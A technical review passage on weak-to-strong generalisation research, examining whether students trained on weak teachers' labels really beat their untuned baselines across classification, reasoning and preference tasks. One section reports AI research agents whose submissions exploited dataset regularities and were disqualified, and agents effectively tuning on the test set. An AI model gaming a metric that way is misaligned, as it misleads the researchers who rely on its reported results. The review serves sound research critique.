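The regular pattern in these results comes partly from the choice of teachers. Goel and colleagues first tried three more teachers, SmolLM 1.7B, Qwen2.5 0.5B and Llama 3.2 1B, but dropped them from the analysis. On some tasks, these teachers were less accurate than the strong student was before training, and training on their labels made the student worse.

Goel and colleagues disclosed that they dropped these runs, which made sense for studying how gains vary with the similarity between two models. For judging weak supervision, though, the dropped runs matter most, because they include tasks on which the untuned model started ahead of its teacher, where PGR could be positive even if fine-tuning made the student worse. They don't give the scores, so we can't tell how large the losses were or whether the harmed students still beat their teachers.

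The dropped runs also cast doubt on EleutherAI's apparent success. EleutherAI reported a positive PGR on all 21 of its informative datasets, but no untuned score. Goel and colleagues used EleutherAI's code and students of about the same size, and their dropped teachers included a newer Qwen model of the same size as EleutherAI's. Some of EleutherAI's students may therefore have performed worse after fine-tuning than before, despite a positive PGR. The two teams used different models and performance measures, so the comparison doesn't establish that this happened, but it is a reason to evaluate those students untuned.

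EleutherAI came closest to testing an untuned model when it trained probes on the frozen Llama model using the weak labels. The probes usually did worse than the fine-tuned student but beat it on a few datasets. This shows that changing the model's weights often helped, but because the probes also learned from the teacher, the comparison doesn't measure what the model could have done without one.

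### Why gains shrink when models are alike

Goel and colleagues found that students gained less from teachers that resembled them. Their measure of resemblance starts from how often two models agree, then subtracts the agreement one would expect by chance:

similarity = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Suppose two models each answer 80% of a set of yes-or-no questions correctly. If their mistakes were unrelated, they would both be right on 64% of the questions and both wrong on 4%, so they would agree on 68%. If they actually agree on 84%, their similarity is (0.84 − 0.68) / (1 − 0.68) = 0.5. The full measure also accounts for each model's confidence.

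Students tended to gain less from training when they were more similar to their teachers, with a correlation of −0.85 between similarity and gain. Goel and colleagues take this as evidence that a student benefits when its teacher has different knowledge. When the two models make the same mistakes, the teacher's labels can correct few of them.

Much of the correlation between similarity and gains may come from students' low starting scores. A student that starts out near guessing on a task will agree with its teacher little more than chance would predict, and it also has the most room to improve. Controlling for the difference in accuracy between teacher and student reduced the correlation to −0.35. This was still statistically significant, but similarity then accounted for only about 12% of the remaining variation in gains, compared with about 72% of the variation before the control.

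Similarity also varied mostly by task and little between pairs of models on the same task, so the result is better evidence about which tasks leave room for weak supervision than about which teacher to choose. Goel and colleagues say that they have shown only a correlation.

### Using weak labels only where the model needs them

If a strong model already knows some of the answers, its developers could keep those and ask the weak teacher only about the rest. *Selective Weak-to-Strong Generalization* turns this idea into a training method, with Qwen-14B as the student:

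1. Prompt the strong model with questions from ARC, a collection of science questions, and mark its answers against the true labels.
2. Train the model to predict from a question whether it will answer correctly.
3. On the target task, use the model's own answer as the training label wherever it gives itself a high enough chance of being right (the threshold is 0.8).
4. For the remaining questions, use the teacher's label, adjusted slightly towards the labels of similar questions.
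5. Fine-tune the strong model on the resulting mixture.

The table gives accuracy in percent for two teachers. The last column is the PGR of the selective method.

| Teacher and task | Teacher | Plain fine-tuning | Confidence loss | Selective method | Ceiling | PGR |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2, SciQ | 64.7 | 77.9 | 82.2 | 83.3 | 93.4 | 0.65 |
| GPT-2, BoolQ | 64.9 | 65.9 | 62.2 | 68.6 | 89.9 | 0.15 |
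| GPT-2, CosmosQA | 67.2 | 72.0 | 73.4 | 75.1 | 89.7 | 0.35 |
| Qwen-1.8B, SciQ | 83.8 | 88.1 | 89.5 | 90.6 | 93.4 | 0.71 |
| Qwen-1.8B, BoolQ | 78.9 | 80.9 | 82.5 | 83.4 | 89.9 | 0.41 |
| Qwen-1.8B, CosmosQA | 79.1 | 81.4 | 81.3 | 83.9 | 89.7 | 0.45 |

The selective method has the highest accuracy of the weakly supervised methods in all six rows, but the comparison omits the untuned strong model. That is strange in a paper about when a strong model can do without its teacher. The researchers had already prompted the untuned model to build their training set for step 2. An appendix also charts its few-shot scores on several tasks, but only to show that some tasks are harder than others.

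The missing score for untuned Qwen-14B could change the conclusion most where the teacher is worst. On BoolQ with the GPT-2 teacher, the best student reached 68.6% and the ceiling was 89.9%, a gap of 21 points. If the untuned model scores between those two figures, even the selective method lowered its accuracy. On SciQ with the better teacher, the gap is less than 3 points. Both halves of the table start from the same untuned model, so evaluating it once per task would be enough to make the comparison.

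The method also benefits from true labels, which the model trains on in step 2. One variant kept this extra training but used the teacher's labels for every question. With the Qwen-1.8B teacher, it achieved about three-quarters of the selective method's improvement over plain fine-tuning on SciQ, two-thirds on BoolQ and a little over a third on CosmosQA. Much of the benefit therefore seems to come from the extra training on ARC rather than from choosing between the two sets of labels.

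The model's ratings of whether it can answer a question are also less reliable on unfamiliar material. After training on ARC, it rated a question it could answer above one it couldn't 89% of the time on SciQ, which also consists of science questions, and about 80% of the time on BoolQ and CosmosQA. On GSM8K, a set of mathematical word problems, it did so 48% of the time, where guessing would give 50%.

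### Where a gain is shown

The table sorts these experiments by whether they show a gain over the untuned model.

| Tasks | Students and teachers | Gain over the untuned model |
|---|---|---|
| Seven language tasks | Small and mid-sized GPT-4-family students | Very likely, since prompting worked poorly |
| The same seven tasks | Largest GPT-4-family students | Unmeasured against a zero-shot prompt; only the confidence loss generally beat a prompt with five weak labels |
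| The other 15 language tasks in the original paper | All GPT-4-family students | Unmeasured |
| Chess puzzles | GPT-4-family students with much weaker teachers | Refuted in some cases |
| 15 language tasks | 7–9B students with the four retained teachers | Shown on average, against a model with a trained classifier layer |
| Some language tasks | 7–9B students with the three dropped teachers | Refuted |
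| 21 language datasets | Llama 3 8B taught by Qwen1.5 0.5B | Unmeasured |
| SciQ, BoolQ and CosmosQA | Qwen-14B taught by GPT-2 or Qwen-1.8B | Unmeasured |

Fine-tuning on labels from a teacher that is less accurate than the untuned model doesn't always do harm. In Uzunoğlu and colleagues' world-knowledge experiments, all six students improved after training on randomly chosen weak labels, even though they were already much more accurate than their teachers. The baselines may explain some of the difference between these results and those of Goel and colleagues. Uzunoğlu and colleagues' untuned models had no training on the question format, so fine-tuning could help just by teaching them the format. Goel and colleagues' students started with a trained classifier layer, so they had probably already made that part of the gain.

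## Does weak supervision improve on the untuned model in reasoning and preference tasks?

In most published experiments on mathematical reasoning, a strong model scores higher after training on a weaker model's solutions than it did with a zero-shot prompt. The gains are often large, but it is hard to tell how much of them comes from the weaker model's supervision. An untuned model can fail by skipping steps or never stating a final answer, even if it can do the mathematics, and training on almost any set of worked solutions might fix this. On chat preferences, AI agents have closed nearly the whole gap between the weak teacher and the strong model's ceiling, but it is also hard to tell what produced that gain.

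### Four examples against seven thousand

In an early test, *Weak-to-Strong Reasoning* (Yang, Ma and Liu, 2024) used Llama 2 70B as the student. One of the teachers was a Gemma 2B model fine-tuned on correct solutions, which scored 25.2% on GSM8K word problems. This teacher wrote solutions to 7,000 further problems, and the student trained on all the solutions, right or wrong. The table compares this with other ways of using the same student.

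| Use of Llama 2 70B on GSM8K | Accuracy (%) |
|---|---|
| Zero-shot prompt | 12.4 |
| Zero-shot prompt that asks for step-by-step reasoning | 18.4 |
| Fine-tuning on all the teacher's solutions | 29.0 |
| Prompt with four of the teacher's solutions | 56.5 |
| Fine-tuning on the student's own solutions, written with that prompt | 58.6 |

The student trained on all the teacher's solutions beat both its teacher and its own zero-shot score. But the untuned model scored almost twice as high when prompted with only four of those solutions. At the teacher's accuracy, we would expect about one of the four to be correct, so they can't have taught the model much arithmetic. Presumably they showed it how to lay out a solution.

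Whether fine-tuning improves on the untuned model therefore depends on how the untuned model is prompted. The PGR figures in the paper imply a ceiling of about 72%. Recovery is 0.20 when measured from the better zero-shot prompt, but −1.8 when measured from the four-example prompt, because training on the weak solutions left the student 27 points below the four-example score. PGR is 0.08 in both cases. Yang and colleagues left the zero-shot scores out of their main results because they were so far below the four-example ones. That choice was sensible, but it makes naive training look much worse.

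On MATH, a set of harder competition problems, the same teacher scored 11.6% and the student scored 10.0% after naive training. The paper treats this as a failure, which it is when the student is compared with the teacher. But the untuned student scored only 7.2% with the better zero-shot prompt, so training may have helped a little. Out of 500 problems, the trained student solved 8 fewer than the teacher and 14 more than the untuned student.

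With a newer student, Llama 3 70B, prompting with examples elicited most of the model's ability on both datasets, and fine-tuning improved performance little or made it worse. The researchers then tested the student on OlympicArena, a much harder set of questions, with Llama 3 8B Instruct as the teacher. The four-example prompt scored 8.6%, below the teacher's 11.8% and the naively trained student's 12.5%. The trained student answered two more of the 313 questions correctly than its teacher.

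### What the teacher added

Two further results from the same paper come closer to isolating the teacher's contribution.

The first concerns which of the student's own solutions to train on. Discarding those that didn't match the teacher's final answer raised GSM8K accuracy by 0.6 points with Gemma 2B as the teacher, 2.6 with Llama 2 7B and 3.1 with Mistral 7B. The gains rose with the teacher's accuracy, which was lowest for Gemma and highest for Mistral. Even a poor teacher can be useful, because two different models seldom reach the same wrong number by chance.

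The other result comes from a second round of training, in which the student learned to prefer one solution over another. With Llama 2 7B as the teacher, the student started this round at 62.6% accuracy. Accuracy rose to 66.2% when each pair included a solution from the teacher, but fell slightly to 62.4% when both solutions came from the student. The student chose the preferred answer by majority vote among its own attempts, so the teacher mostly supplied examples of plausible mistakes. This single comparison on one dataset suggests that the gain depended on the teacher's solutions and not on the training method alone.

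### Reasoning traces from small models

Researchers have since studied longer solutions. A reasoning trace is the working that a model writes before its final answer, often with checks and several stages. Developers usually train models to write good traces through reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts problems and training makes the successful attempts more likely. This takes a lot of computing power. *Incentivizing Strong Reasoning from Weak Supervision*, published at the EACL conference in March 2026, tested whether a strong model could learn to write good traces by copying a small model already trained with reinforcement learning.

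The teachers, Qwen2.5 models with 0.5 to 14 billion parameters, wrote traces for problems from MATH. Three larger or more specialised Qwen2.5 students then trained on those traces. The teachers' own reinforcement learning had also used MATH training problems, so they may have labelled questions they had already trained on. Burns and colleagues avoided this by splitting the data.

The researchers tested every model on five benchmarks: MATH, OlympiadBench, Minerva, AMC and GPQA. The first four are mainly mathematical, and GPQA has graduate-level science questions. They also trained each student directly with reinforcement learning and used that score as the ceiling. The table shows students trained on all of a teacher's traces, including those with wrong answers. Scores are percentages averaged over the five benchmarks, and PGR and recovery are calculated from these averages.

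| Teacher and student | Teacher | Untuned | Student | Reinforcement learning | PGR | Recovery |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5B, Math-7B | 21.2 | 30.7 | 31.8 | 49.3 | 0.38 | 0.06 |
| 1.5B, Math-7B | 30.9 | 30.7 | 45.6 | 49.3 | 0.80 | 0.80 |
| 1.5B, 14B | 30.9 | 35.9 | 42.6 | 54.7 | 0.49 | 0.36 |
| 7B, 14B | 50.5 | 35.9 | 49.9 | 54.7 | −0.14 | 0.74 |
| 1.5B, 32B | 30.9 | 38.9 | 45.4 | 59.6 | 0.51 | 0.31 |
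| 7B, 32B | 50.5 | 38.9 | 56.4 | 59.6 | 0.66 | 0.85 |
| 14B, 32B | 54.7 | 38.9 | 58.7 | 59.6 | 0.83 | 0.96 |

Every student scored higher on average than it did untuned, and six of the seven gained more than 6 points. This result is stronger than most of those from the classification experiments because the researchers published the untuned scores.

The 14B student trained by the 7B teacher gained 14 points but still finished slightly below its teacher, so this success would count as a failure if judged against the teacher. The teacher had been through reinforcement learning and started 14.6 points ahead. In this pair and the two in which 7B and 14B teachers trained the 32B student, the "weak" teacher was smaller than the student but better at the task, so the gains look like ordinary teaching.

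The three pairs with the 1.5B teacher are closer to the case that interests alignment researchers. The maths-specialised 7B student gained 14.9 points, the 14B student 6.7 and the 32B student 6.5. The 14B and 32B students scored higher, at 45.9% and 49.6%, when trained on LIMO, a small collection of carefully chosen solutions, so a developer who could get a few good solutions would have done better to use those.

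### The 94% figure

*Incentivizing Strong Reasoning from Weak Supervision* reports in its abstract that weak supervision recovered close to 94% of the gains from reinforcement learning. The figure comes from one teacher-student pair on one test, MATH. The 1.5B teacher scored 59.0%, the untuned Math-7B student 60.2%, the trained student 79.0% and the same student after reinforcement learning 80.2%. The paper measures recovery from the teacher's score, as PGR does, and gets 20.0/21.2 = 0.94. Measuring from the untuned student's score gives 18.8/20.0, which is also 0.94, because the teacher and the untuned student had similar scores.

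To get this result, though, the researchers used the true answers to keep only the traces that reached the correct final answer. Supervisors who couldn't check the answers couldn't filter the traces this way. Trained on all the traces, the student reached 71.2%, and recovery was 0.55.

The paper's averages can also mislead, because it averages a separate ratio for each of the five tests, and a ratio can be high for a poor student when the teacher outscores the supposed ceiling. On AMC, the 7B teacher scored 65.0%, the 14B student scored 57.5% after training, and the ceiling, which is the same 14B model after reinforcement learning, scored 60.0%. The student scored lowest, but dividing its difference from the teacher (−7.5) by the ceiling's difference from the teacher (−5) gives 150%. This helps explain how the paper can report an average of 53% for that pair even though the student's average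 accuracy was below its teacher's.

### A student that lost ground

Training with the smallest teacher (0.5B) did damage that the averages don't show. The table shows the results, in percent, for Math-7B after training on all of that teacher's traces. The "Paper's score" column is the ratio measured from the teacher.

| Test | Teacher | Untuned | Student | Reinforcement learning | Paper's score | Recovery |
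|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATH | 32.2 | 60.2 | 52.0 | 80.2 | 0.41 | −0.41 |
| OlympiadBench | 9.8 | 25.6 | 16.3 | 42.4 | 0.20 | −0.56 |
| AMC | 22.5 | 40.0 | 35.0 | 57.5 | 0.36 | −0.29 |
| Minerva | 9.9 | 13.6 | 26.8 | 38.2 | 0.60 | 0.54 |
| GPQA | 31.8 | 14.1 | 28.8 | 28.3 | 0.86 | 1.04 |

On three of the five tests the student fell below its starting point, and each time the paper's score is positive. This is the order W < S < B from the earlier table, with all four scores in print. The loss on AMC is only two questions out of 40, but on MATH it is 41 problems out of 500. When the researchers kept only the traces with correct answers, the student rose above its starting point on all five tests. (There is one other loss among the students that trained on all traces: the 32B student with the 1.5B teacher dropped by a single question on GPQA.)

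The gain on GPQA probably has little to do with scientific ability. GPQA questions have four options, so guessing would score about 25%. The untuned student scored 14%, probably because it failed to give a readable answer much of the time. About 11 of the 15 points it gained only brought it up to chance.

### Traces with wrong answers

If students mainly learn from the teacher how to work through a problem, the teacher's final answers shouldn't matter much. The researchers tested this by training students only on traces that ended in a wrong answer. The table gives average accuracy in percent.

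| Student and teacher | Untuned | Wrong answers only | Correct answers only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Math-7B, 1.5B | 30.7 | 43.8 | 50.8 |
| 14B, 7B | 35.9 | 50.3 | 53.2 |
| 32B, 14B | 38.9 | 55.9 | 59.8 |

Traces with wrong answers produced 65% to 83% as much improvement as traces with correct answers. The wrong-answer traces were still informative, since a trace can contain many sound steps and one error. But the result rules out the simplest explanation of the gains, that the student improves because the teacher supplies correct answers.

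Two other findings support this. The untuned 32B student wrote about 600 tokens (words or parts of words) per response on AMC. It wrote about 1,120 after reinforcement learning and about 1,370 after training on the 1.5B teacher's traces. The researchers also tried a 32B teacher that had never been trained to reason at length. It was more accurate on AMC than the 1.5B teacher (42.5% against 27.5%), but Math-7B learned less from it. The student reached 67.2% on MATH with the 32B teacher and 71.2% with the 1.5B teacher.

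The researchers conclude that a teacher's ability to reason explicitly matters more than its size or accuracy. That seems right for these models, but it makes the choice of untuned baseline more important. If the students mainly learned to reason at greater length, a few long examples in a prompt might have brought out part of the same ability in the untuned model, as they did for Llama 2. The study compares its students only with a zero-shot baseline.

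### Reinforcement learning from poor rewards

Weak supervision can also come from a poor reward signal, without a teacher model. In *When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?*, Rahman, Shen and colleagues (2026) studied reinforcement learning with very few problems, a corrupted answer key, or a reward based on the model's own outputs instead of an answer key. They define generalisation as improvement on test benchmarks after training, so their baseline is always the model before training.

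Some models improved with very few training problems. With eight, Qwen2.5-1.5B had gained 32 points on MATH by the time its training reward levelled off, while Llama 3.2 3B Instruct gained 11. Llama's faster rise to the maximum reward, in 55 steps instead of 170, turned out to be a bad sign.

In the noisy setting, the researchers replaced some correct answers with the model's own most common wrong answer. Qwen models kept improving on mathematics and science with up to 70% of the answers corrupted. Llama models got worse results on those subjects once half the answers were wrong, as did Qwen models on graph puzzles. Rewards without any answer key were the least reliable. Rewarding a model for agreeing with its own majority answer helped only the maths-specialised Qwen models, and rewarding it for confidence led to collapse in every setting.

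Rahman and colleagues identified properties of the untuned model that predicted these outcomes. One was pretraining on relevant material. Another was the faithfulness of its reasoning, meaning whether the written steps support the final answer, as judged by another language model. The variety of a model's answers did not predict success, though one might expect variety to help it explore. Llama's answers to mathematics problems were more varied than Qwen's, but its steps often failed to support its correct answers. The researchers infer that Llama was memorising the training problems.

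A comparison between two model families can't show which of their many differences matters, so the researchers also tried to improve the weaker one. They further pretrained some copies of the Llama 3.2 3B base model on 52 billion tokens of mathematics. They then fine-tuned copies on about 43,500 problems, either with full reasoning traces or with the final solutions alone. Fine-tuning on traces made the reasoning more faithful and allowed substantial gains from eight problems and from majority voting. Copies with both the extra pretraining and the traces improved in all three settings.

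These traces all ended in verified correct answers, so the repair relied on good supervision before the researchers introduced the poor rewards. The comparison with the untuned model also depended on the set-up. The Instruct version of Llama gained 11 points from eight problems in the first experiment but did not improve when the researchers used it as a reference in the second. They allowed longer responses in the second experiment, which may explain the difference.

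Rahman and colleagues also cite earlier work in which random or incorrect rewards sometimes improved models as much as correct ones did. Accurate feedback can't explain those models' gains over their untuned versions.

### Chat preferences and the automated researchers

Anthropic's study with AI agents returned to reward modelling, where Burns and colleagues had their weakest results. The human researchers' best PGR was 0.23, and the agents' was 0.97. The teacher was Qwen1.5-0.5B-Chat and the student was Qwen3-4B-Base. The main task was to predict which of two chat replies people prefer, and the other two were to judge whether mathematical solutions and code were correct.

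Wen and colleagues ran five baselines, two of which did not train on the teacher's labels. One was a zero-shot prompt that Anthropic had optimised for its own base models. The other was unsupervised elicitation, which built on the student's zero-shot predictions. Of the remaining three, one trained the student on all the teacher's labels, one trained it only on the confident labels, and one trained it to write critiques that helped the teacher judge.

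These are the right baselines for the question, but the article gives their individual scores only in a chart. According to the text, most baselines had a PGR of around 0.2. The unsupervised method was one of the four that the researchers tuned to get the 0.23 result, so it scored at most 0.23 on chat preferences. The figure captions suggest that Burns and colleagues' method was the best of the four, which would put weak labels ahead of unsupervised training by an unstated margin.

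How much the zero-shot score matters follows from the earlier formula, rearranged:

recovery = (PGR − PGR₀) / (1 − PGR₀)

Suppose the optimised prompt had a PGR of 0.2, like most of the baselines. The best human-tuned method would then have a recovery of (0.23 − 0.2)/0.8, or about 0.04, so training on weak labels would have achieved almost nothing. If the prompt had a PGR of 0, recovery would be 0.23. The agents' result depends much less on the prompt's PGR. With a prompt at 0.2, their PGR of 0.97 becomes a recovery of 0.96.

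The agents' students therefore almost certainly beat the untuned model by a wide margin. It is harder to tell how much of the improvement came from the weak labels, because the agents' methods relied on them to very different degrees.

- One method, with a PGR of 0.68, used the labels throughout. The student trained first on the half that the teacher was most confident about, then on all of them.
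- Another, with a PGR of 0.93, began by searching the student's internal states for a direction that separated better replies from worse ones, without using labels. The weak labels showed which end of that direction meant "better" and helped to weight the training examples. A later stage rewarded the student for giving confident answers that stayed the same when the two replies swapped places, again without labels.

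The second method also averaged the predictions of 16 trained copies. If the ceiling was a single model trained on true labels, some of the 0.93 comes from the averaging, which would probably have raised the ceiling too. Because the agents could submit predictions for scoring as often as they liked, they were in effect tuning their methods on the test set, so results on tasks they hadn't tuned for are better evidence.

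### Why some methods failed on code

Anthropic applied the two best methods from the chat task to the other tasks. The best one had a PGR of 0.94 on mathematics and 0.47 on code, about double the human-tuned baseline. The second had a PGR of 0.75 on mathematics but worsened performance on code. Wen and colleagues say it failed on code because it relied heavily on the student's zero-shot predictions, which were much weaker on code than on mathematics.

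As an example of such reliance, one of the agents' methods treats the untuned student's prediction as a first estimate and uses Bayes' rule to update it with the teacher's noisy label. Suppose the teacher labels a solution correct and is right 60% of the time, so its label multiplies the odds by 60/40 = 1.5. If the untuned student gives the solution a 20% chance of being correct (odds of 0.25), the combined odds are 0.375, or a probability of 27%, and the training label flips from "correct" to "incorrect".

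If the student's estimates are well founded, replacing weak labels with them corrects many of the teacher's mistakes. If the student is confident but no better than guessing, it replaces labels that were right 60% of the time with labels that are right closer to half the time, and then trains on those worse labels. A method of this kind therefore works best where the untuned model is already good at the task, which is also where that head start adds the most to PGR.

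This is the method whose half-point gain on Claude Sonnet 4 was within the noise. Wen and colleagues explain that the base model's preferences between chat replies were too weak to correct many labels. They suspect they failed to elicit what the model knew, because they only asked it to choose between A and B immediately, without reasoning first. Anthropic's summary calls this the agents' most effective method, but the technical account reports a PGR of 0.78 for it on the chat task, well below the record of 0.97. The production test is therefore weak evidence about whether the record-setting method would transfer.

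### A high score with no weak supervision

Some of the submissions that Anthropic disqualified used neither the teacher's labels nor the student's knowledge. On mathematics and code, some exploited regularities in the datasets. These submissions also did well on separate test problems meant to differ from the training data, because those problems contained the same regularities. Wen and colleagues therefore kept mathematics and code out of the main search.

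PGR depends only on the accuracy of the final predictions, so it could not be used to distinguish such submissions from real weak-to-strong learning. Recovery has the same weakness, because any gain over the untuned model counts as an effect of weak supervision, whether it came from the teacher's labels, longer reasoning, averaging over many copies or a quirk of the data.

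## What counts as the strong model without weak supervision?

The strong model "without weak supervision" could be one that answers a zero-shot prompt, one that has trained on its own answers, or something in between. These baselines can score very differently, so a student may beat one and lose to another. In *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models*, Wen, Ankner and colleagues (2025) tested a 70-billion-parameter Llama 3 model on judging which of two chat replies was better. With a zero-shot prompt, it scored about 50%, which is no better than guessing. Training on human labels raised its score to 65.5%, but training on its own labels instead raised it to 68.0%.

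The table lists six baselines, from the least demanding to the most.

| Baseline | What it shares with the student | What a win over it rules out | How true labels can slip in |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain zero-shot prompt | The model and the test | The student could already do this well with that prompt | Researchers report whichever prompt scored best |
| Optimised prompt | The same, with more effort to bring out the model's ability | A poor prompt explains the gain | Researchers tune the wording or settings on labelled examples |
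| Few-shot prompt | Also some examples of the task | The student only learned what an answer should look like | The examples contain correct answers |
| Training on the model's own labels | Also the training questions and method | Practice on the questions explains the gain | True labels decide when to stop or which answers to keep |
| Unsupervised elicitation | The same, with labels chosen for consistency | The strong model could have supplied equally good labels | The data are balanced in advance, or researchers pick the best variant by test score |
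| Training on shuffled or random labels | The questions, the method and the mix of labels | Training on any labels would have worked | True labels decide which questions or runs to include |

The order reflects how much of the student's training each baseline reproduces, not how well it scores. A model trained on random labels can easily do worse than one with a good prompt.

### How much a prompt can change

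In *Spurious Rewards*, Shao, Li and colleagues (2025) tried several prompts on Qwen2.5-Math-7B, one of the students in the experiments on reasoning traces, without further training. They tested it on MATH-500, a set of 500 problems from MATH.

| Prompt | Accuracy (%) | Answers in a readable format (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen's default prompt | 49.4 | 78.9 |
| The label "Math Problem:" before the question | 55.8 | 72.1 |
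| A prompt from an evaluation study, Sober | 61.6 | 93.1 |
| A prompt from a training project, SimpleRL-Zoo | 63.2 | 85.4 |
| An answer that must begin "Let's solve this using Python" | 64.4 | not given |
| A paragraph of Latin placeholder text before the question | 68.8 | 84.1 |

The placeholder text has nothing to do with mathematics, yet it beat every sensible prompt. Readable answers explain little of its lead, because the prompt with the most readable answers scored 7 points lower than the placeholder.

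In the reasoning-trace experiments, this model scored 60.2% untuned and 52.0% after training with the 0.5B teacher, which counted as a loss. It would count as a gain against the 49.4% that Shao and colleagues measured with Qwen's default prompt. With the 1.5B teacher, recovery was 0.55 using the reported baseline, but it would be 0.71 using the default-prompt score and 0.21 using the score with the Latin text. These comparisons are rough, since the two teams may have used different settings and a better prompt might have helped the students too.

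An optimised prompt is a fairer baseline, but picking the best of 32 prompts by accuracy uses up to five bits of information about the true answers, as much as five yes-or-no labels can carry. If researchers pick the prompt on the test questions themselves, luck will also inflate its score.

Poor baselines seem to be common in research on reinforcement learning. Chandak, Goel and Prabhu checked seven widely shared papers, including *Spurious Rewards*, against the model developers' official scores and standardised evaluations. Most of the papers had under-reported what the models could do before training. In quite a few cases, the trained model scored below a properly measured untuned one. Their suggested fixes are simple: reading answers correctly, using the recommended sampling settings, allowing long enough responses and adding a few examples to the prompt. Some of the official scores used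 few-shot prompts while the trained models had none, which they concede is not fully fair. But they argue that a method said to improve reasoning should at least beat a few-shot prompt, which requires no training.

A few-shot prompt also shows the model what an answer should look like, so it is a harder baseline to beat than instructions alone. Whether it is free of supervision depends on who answered the examples. The four worked solutions that tripled Llama 2 70B's score on word problems came from the weak teacher, so strictly speaking that baseline had a little weak supervision. Examples with true answers give the baseline information that the student never had. To avoid outside labels altogether, the strong model would have to answer the examples itself.

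### Learning from its own labels

Researchers can measure how much the strong model gains just from training on a set of questions, which no prompt can show, by keeping the training and replacing the teacher's labels with the strong model's own. Uzunoğlu and colleagues came close to this comparison in their mathematics experiments. A Qwen3 teacher answered problems from Omni-MATH, a collection of olympiad-style problems, and the student then trained on those problems by reinforcement learning, with a reward for matching the teacher's answer. The researchers tested the student on AIME, a hard competition for American high-school students. The table shows results without the trust function that filtered labels in their main method.

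| Teacher | Teacher's score (%) | Student | Untuned (%) | After training on teacher's labels (%) | After training on true labels (%) | Recovery |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B | 4.3 | Qwen3-4B | 10.9 | 19.6 | 22.9 | 0.73 |
| Qwen3-1.7B | 4.3 | Qwen3-8B | 18.9 | 26.0 | 27.4 | 0.84 |
| Qwen3-4B | 10.9 | Qwen3-8B | 18.9 | 27.2 | 28.7 | 0.85 |
| Qwen3-8B | 18.9 | Qwen3-8B | 18.9 | 26.8 | 28.4 | 0.83 |

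The 8B student gained 7.1 points with the 1.7B model as its teacher and 7.9 points when it was its own teacher. It didn't need a weak teacher to improve this much, so the 7.1-point gain is poor evidence that the 1.7B model taught it anything.

A model can learn from its own labels if its answers vary from one attempt to the next. In these experiments, the teacher generated each label by taking the most likely token at each step. If these labels are right more often than a typical attempt, rewarding the model for matching them will reduce some of its occasional mistakes. Training may also teach the model to finish within the length limit and state its answer clearly.

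The comparison isn't perfectly controlled. The researchers set the number of training problems partly by how many the teacher had answered correctly, so the self-taught student probably trained on more problems than the 1.7B teacher's student. (The filtered sets, which were meant to match the unfiltered ones in size, had 561 and 416 problems.) The researchers also used true answers to select the "unfiltered" labels. They calculated the model's accuracy at each level of difficulty, then weighted the random selection accordingly. Anyone without true answers would have to select the problems differently, and might get noisier labels.

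EleutherAI tried a related idea it called strong-to-strong training. It first trained Llama 3 8B on the weak teacher's labels in the usual way. The resulting student then relabelled its own training data, and a fresh copy of Llama trained on the new labels. EleutherAI hoped the student's labels would contain fewer mistakes than the teacher's, so that even a model that imitated them perfectly would do no worse than the first student. After two rounds, the new students did not consistently beat the first one.

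EleutherAI took this and its other negative results to suggest that plain weak-to-strong training may already bring out nearly everything the model knows about these tasks. That may be right, but the experiment can't show whether the weak teacher was necessary, because the teacher's labels started the process and Llama was never trained on labels from its own zero-shot answers.

### Unsupervised elicitation

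A model's zero-shot answers may be poor labels even if the model has the relevant knowledge. In unsupervised elicitation, researchers look for better labels without any outside source of answers. Wen and colleagues did this with a method called internal coherence maximization (ICM), which searches for a set of labels that fit together. It scores a set of labels D as

U(D) = α × P(D) − I(D)

P(D) measures mutual predictability. It is the sum of the log probabilities the model assigns to each example's label when given all the other examples with their labels. I(D) counts contradictions, such as two different answers to one problem that are both marked correct. The constant α sets the balance between the two. Without I(D), the search could score highly by giving every example the same label.

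The search goes as follows:

1. Give random labels to a few examples, typically eight.
2. Pick another example and give it the label that the model finds most likely in light of the others.
3. Repair any contradictions this creates, changing older labels if necessary.
4. Keep the change if it raises U. If it lowers U, keep it only sometimes, and less often as the search goes on.
5. Repeat, returning to some earlier examples, then fine-tune the model on the finished labels.

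Wen and colleagues tested this with Llama 3 models, using the 8B model for mathematics and the 70B model for the other tasks. The table gives accuracy in percent. The comparison labels are true labels, except on chat replies, where they come from one human annotator per example.

| Task | Optimised zero-shot prompt | Fine-tuning on ICM labels | Fine-tuning on comparison labels |
|---|---|---|---|
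| Judging solutions to word problems (GSM8K) | 48 | 77.0 | 78.1 |
| Judging answers that test common misconceptions (TruthfulQA) | 60 | 90.9 | 92.0 |
| Judging chat replies (Alpaca) | 50 | 68.0 | 65.5 |

The zero-shot scores are at or not far above chance, even though Anthropic had heavily optimised the prompt for its own base models. A weakly supervised student that scored 70% on the word problems would be 22 points above the zero-shot score but 7 points below the unsupervised method.

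The method also worked at a larger scale. Anthropic used it to train a reward model from the Claude 4 Sonnet base model, then trained an assistant against that reward model. On average, the assistant scored about as well as one based on production-quality human labels, doing better on chat and safety but worse on mathematics and coding. The unsupervised reward model was less accurate on average than the one trained on 5,000 human-labelled comparisons, but more accurate than one trained on 512. Good outside labels can therefore still add to what a strong model brings out by itself.

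To test whether these tasks simply tolerate mistakes in the labels, Wen and colleagues flipped some true labels at random until the set was exactly as accurate as the ICM labels. The ICM labels worked substantially better as examples in a prompt. Wen and colleagues suspect that the ICM labels fit the model's own understanding of the task more closely. If so, a teacher's accuracy does not fully predict how useful its labels will be.

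*Self-Improvement as Coherence Optimization* (2026) proposes a theoretical explanation for why such methods work. It treats coherence, roughly the joint probability the model assigns to its own answers, as a safeguard against overfitting, because labels that agree with what the model learned in pretraining are a simpler hypothesis than labels with many exceptions. The search for coherence uses no labels, but the paper calls the full training pipeline semi-supervised. "Unsupervised" here means only that nobody supplied labels for the task.

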